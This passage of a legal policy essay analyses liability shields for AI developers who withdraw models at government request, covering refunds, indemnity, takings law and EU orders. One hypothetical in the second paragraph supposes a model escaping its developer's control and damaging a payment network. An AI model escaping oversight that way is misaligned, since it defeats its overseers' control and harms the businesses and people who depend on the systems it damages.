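If a White House aide calls a developer and asks it to take down a model within 90 minutes, the call doesn't qualify for protection. The developer can ask for an email from one of the four named officials and, once it arrives, switch off the model with protection. If the Deputy Secretary of Commerce made the call himself, the developer could act at once, but for a day it would bear the risk that he never sends his confirmation. The clause would have given Anthropic a quick way to test how serious officials were on 12 June, but it wouldn't have settled the disagreement about the danger.

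In the next case, a model escapes its developer's control and damages a payment network, and the Secretary of Homeland Security issues a valid order to shut it down. The developer complies within an hour. A bank that had negotiated an uptime guarantee sues for $5 million in lost profits. The developer would probably win under ordinary contract law because the order prevented it from performing, but it might first have to litigate how hard it tried to get the order withdrawn. With the clause, the judge can dismiss the case without that dispute once the developer produces the order and proof of the notice and refund.

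Now suppose the developer obeys an order and, four months later, an appeals court annuls it because no covered incident had occurred. The developer keeps its protection for those four months and has two days to restore service. Its lawyers may have advised that the order was weak, as outside lawyers said of the June directive, but the developer would still be protected because it didn't know the order was unlawful. The outcome is much harder on customers, who lost a service for four months because of an unlawful act and get only refunds. They would struggle to recover the rest of their losses from the government, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the main law on suing the United States for wrongs, excludes claims for interference with contracts.

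The last case is the June cut-off, in which officials restricted foreign nationals and the developer, unable to check nationality, shut out everyone. Under the clause, a developer in that position would have three days of guaranteed protection against claims by its American customers. It would then have to show that it still couldn't serve them without also serving foreign nationals. By the second week, it might have to explain why it hadn't restored access for a law firm that had offered to certify its staff's citizenship. Resolving that dispute would probably require evidence, so the developer would lose the benefit of a quick dismissal. The three-day figure is arbitrary, but with a fixed period engineers would know how long they have.

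The June directive also rested on export-control law, so the sample clause would not have covered it. A drafter who wants to protect compliance with orders under other statutes would have to list those statutes. That would extend the shield to powers that Congress never designed for AI models, which is a reason to give officials a proper power to order withdrawals first.

### Cheap pressure on companies

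A shield makes it easier for a company to agree to bad requests as well as good ones. At present, a developer can refuse politely by telling an official that its customers would sue, which doesn't accuse the official of anything. If Congress removes that excuse, an official who dislikes a model's answers or wants to help a competitor meets less resistance. Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits, and that this endangers constitutionally protected expression.

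The objection has limited force against a request to withdraw a whole model, since the developer would still lose sales. It is much stronger against a request to cut off one customer, because the developer gives up little revenue, the customer may lose its business, and the official may never have to explain why. The foreign telecoms company that lost access to Mythos in spring 2026 was in roughly this position. The sample clause therefore does not protect developers who comply with requests aimed at named customers, and officials who want to cut off a customer would need an order.

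The power to issue orders also needs limits. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of violating the service's terms. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order a developer to use that capability. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but terms of service are long and cover much lawful behaviour. Congress could remove the reference to terms of service without weakening the bill's response to a dangerous system.

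Lawmakers and companies have proposed other safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have ordered a study of jawboning by federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, but its summary lists no such study. The Act would require the Commerce Secretary to send each emergency order to Congress within three days, and its exclusivity clause would let a developer ask a court to block action outside the Act's procedure. That clause applies only if an imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of officials' grounds for acting, so an official who cited foreign policy instead could argue that it didn't apply.

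Anthropic has proposed a stronger check in a draft bill, which The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other department could suspend one. An official with an improper motive would have to give his reasons to a judge who doesn't work for him. A court order would also give the developer a strong defence against customers' claims, so the developer would hardly need a shield. The proposal suits Anthropic, which had to withdraw its two newest models after a letter from the Commerce Department, and the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is high. Judges can issue emergency orders within hours, but officials would need to prepare evidence first.

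Congress could combine these ideas by shielding companies that comply with an official's request for up to seven days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials could still act quickly, and the judge's review would come when customers' losses begin to grow. However, officials could misuse the shield during the first week, when the main restraint would be the developer's interest in its sales.

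### Who pays

Even if the law bars claims over a withdrawal, somebody still bears the loss, which was $1.5 billion in lost profits in the earlier example.

Leaving the loss with customers costs everyone else the least. Customers know best how much they depend on the model, and a company that keeps a second supplier ready can avoid much of the damage. But a subscriber who paid for a service and received nothing has a reasonable complaint, and a developer shouldn't profit from a withdrawal by keeping the subscriber's money.

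Refunds solve that problem at a modest cost. The hypothetical developer would refund roughly $85 million over 19 days, including $61 million to subscribers who kept an older model and $24 million to businesses with reserved capacity. That is $30 million less than the claims it faced after a request. A developer with strict terms faced only $35 million in claims, so it would do better to rely on its contracts than on the shield. But if the developer has promised important customers compensation for lost profits, the shield would cancel those promises, which added $147 million to the possible claims. The sample clause is therefore worth most to developers with large negotiated contracts, whose customers would lose protection they had bargained for.

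Government indemnity would protect both sides, but a developer can't assume it will get any. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), two chemical companies, Hercules and Thompson, failed to make the government reimburse them for their shares of the industry's $180 million Agent Orange settlement with veterans. Hercules had paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. The government had required both companies to make the herbicide to its specifications, and they argued that it had thereby implicitly promised to cover them.

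The Supreme Court ruled against the companies by six votes to two. It doubted that any official would have made such a promise, because an open-ended indemnity commits money that Congress hasn't appropriated, which the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids federal employees to do. The Court also noted that Congress has authorised indemnities by statute when it wanted them. These companies had acted under compulsion, so a developer that merely agreed to a request would have an even weaker case. If an official says on the phone that the government will "take care of" any lawsuits, the developer shouldn't rely on the promise.

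Congress could authorise a capped indemnity for withdrawals. The main attraction is that officials would have to consider the cost of a request, but only if the money comes from their own department's budget. The Treasury pays most judgments against the United States from a permanent account called the Judgment Fund, and the officials responsible rarely notice the cost.

A compensation fund would pay customers directly, so they wouldn't have to sue. The main precedent is the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (the PREP Act). It gives makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products broad immunity, and people with serious injuries can apply to a federal programme for compensation instead of suing. The FRONTIER Act uses the PREP Act's definition of wilful misconduct for the auditors' immunity.

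The programme coped badly with Covid-19. It received about 500 claims in its first decade, then more than 13,000 about Covid-19 products by mid-2024. By then it had decided only about a quarter of all claims and found fewer than 100 eligible. It had paid about $6.5 million, mostly for claims about the 2009 flu vaccine. Many claims lacked medical records or missed the one-year deadline, so the low approval rate doesn't prove that officials treated applicants unfairly. But people waited years for decisions and couldn't go to court if they lost.

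A fund for AI withdrawals wouldn't have to settle difficult medical questions, but it would receive far more claims, most of them tiny. A $2.50 claim isn't worth a subscriber's time to file or an official's time to read. The developer already has the subscriber's payment details and can credit her account automatically.

| Who pays | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | No administration, and they have reason to keep a backup | They pay for a service they don't get |
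| Developer, through refunds | Fast and automatic | Doesn't cover customers' other losses |
| Government, through indemnity | Officials consider the cost, if their own budget pays | Needs a statute and could be very expensive |
| Compensation fund | Customers needn't sue | Slow, and wasteful for small claims |

For a lawful withdrawal, the best compromise is to refund customers and leave other losses to them and their insurers. If a court annuls the order, customers should be able to recover the extra cost of substitute models from the department that issued it, up to a cap, because they would otherwise be paying for the government's mistake. In the example, this would cost $34 million over 19 days, which is small for a federal department but large enough that its lawyers would take it into account.

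### Whether abolishing claims is a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Customers could argue that a shield takes their contracts or their right to sue.

*Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) weighs against the argument about contracts. During the First World War, the Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate well below the market price, but it lost the bargain when the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire 1918 production of plate. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. A withdrawal frustrates customers' contracts in much the same way, and the government doesn't even acquire the model.

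Abolishing the right to sue raises a separate problem, although customers who sign their contracts after the shield becomes law have little ground to object. A customer who is already suing has a better argument, but even that is uncertain. In *Ileto v. Glock* (2009), the Ninth Circuit upheld a law that ended pending suits against gun makers, reasoning that a claim isn't vested property until the plaintiff has a final judgment. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court let the president end American companies' lawsuits against Iran without deciding whether the government owed them compensation.

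A customer who negotiated a guarantee before the law passed and lost service afterward would have the strongest challenge to the sample clause. A court would probably consider how much she lost, what she could reasonably have expected, and the law's public purpose. Refunds would help the government defend the clause. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld the cap on liability for nuclear accidents, partly because Congress had given victims a reasonable substitute for an ordinary lawsuit.

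Even if customers successfully challenged the shield as a taking, the developer might still be protected from liability. The usual remedy for a taking is money from the government, which customers can seek in the Court of Federal Claims, so the shield would stand and taxpayers would pay. Congress can reduce the risk to taxpayers by applying the shield only to requests made after the law takes effect, and by giving developers and customers a few months' warning so that they can revise their contracts.

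### Where a US shield stops

American judges would apply the shield, but a court in Dublin or Munich would start with the law that governs the contract. Under the EU's Rome I Regulation, that is usually the law the parties chose. A court may also give effect to certain rules of the country where the parties were to perform the contract, if those rules make performance unlawful. A US order to stop serving a model might qualify if the judge thinks the developer performs the contract where its servers are. A request can't qualify because it doesn't make performance unlawful, and neither does the shield, which only stops people from suing.

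A European judge could still consider the request when deciding whether the developer was at fault for the breach. A contract could also settle that question with a force majeure clause that names government requests. Such a clause would protect the developer better against a business than against a consumer, because the developer can't remove a consumer's rights to a price reduction.

A customer who wins a judgment abroad might ask an American court to enforce it. Congress could bar American courts from doing so, as it did in the SPEECH Act of 2010 for foreign libel judgments that fall short of US protections for free speech. A similar rule could protect a developer's assets in the United States, but not its bank accounts, offices and revenue in Europe.

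Foreign governments can also demand withdrawals, and the sample clause gives no protection for obeying them. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The request is in substance an order, because a provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. For the hypothetical developer with $47 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion, far more than its customers' likely claims, so fear of lawsuits would hardly delay its compliance. The Act doesn't bar customers from suing over such a withdrawal, so national contract law decides those suits.

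Suppose the European Commission issues an order against a model in Europe, and the developer switches the model off everywhere because that is easier. If a customer in Ohio sues, the developer could cite Section 264 of the Restatement, which covers foreign orders. But this order applied only to Europe, so the developer would have to show that it couldn't keep serving Ohio. Congress could extend the US shield to foreign demands, but a foreign regulator could then cancel American customers' claims without answering to Congress or American voters. It would be wiser to leave withdrawals prompted by foreign demands to ordinary contract law, which gives the developer a reason to keep the model running where no government has objected.
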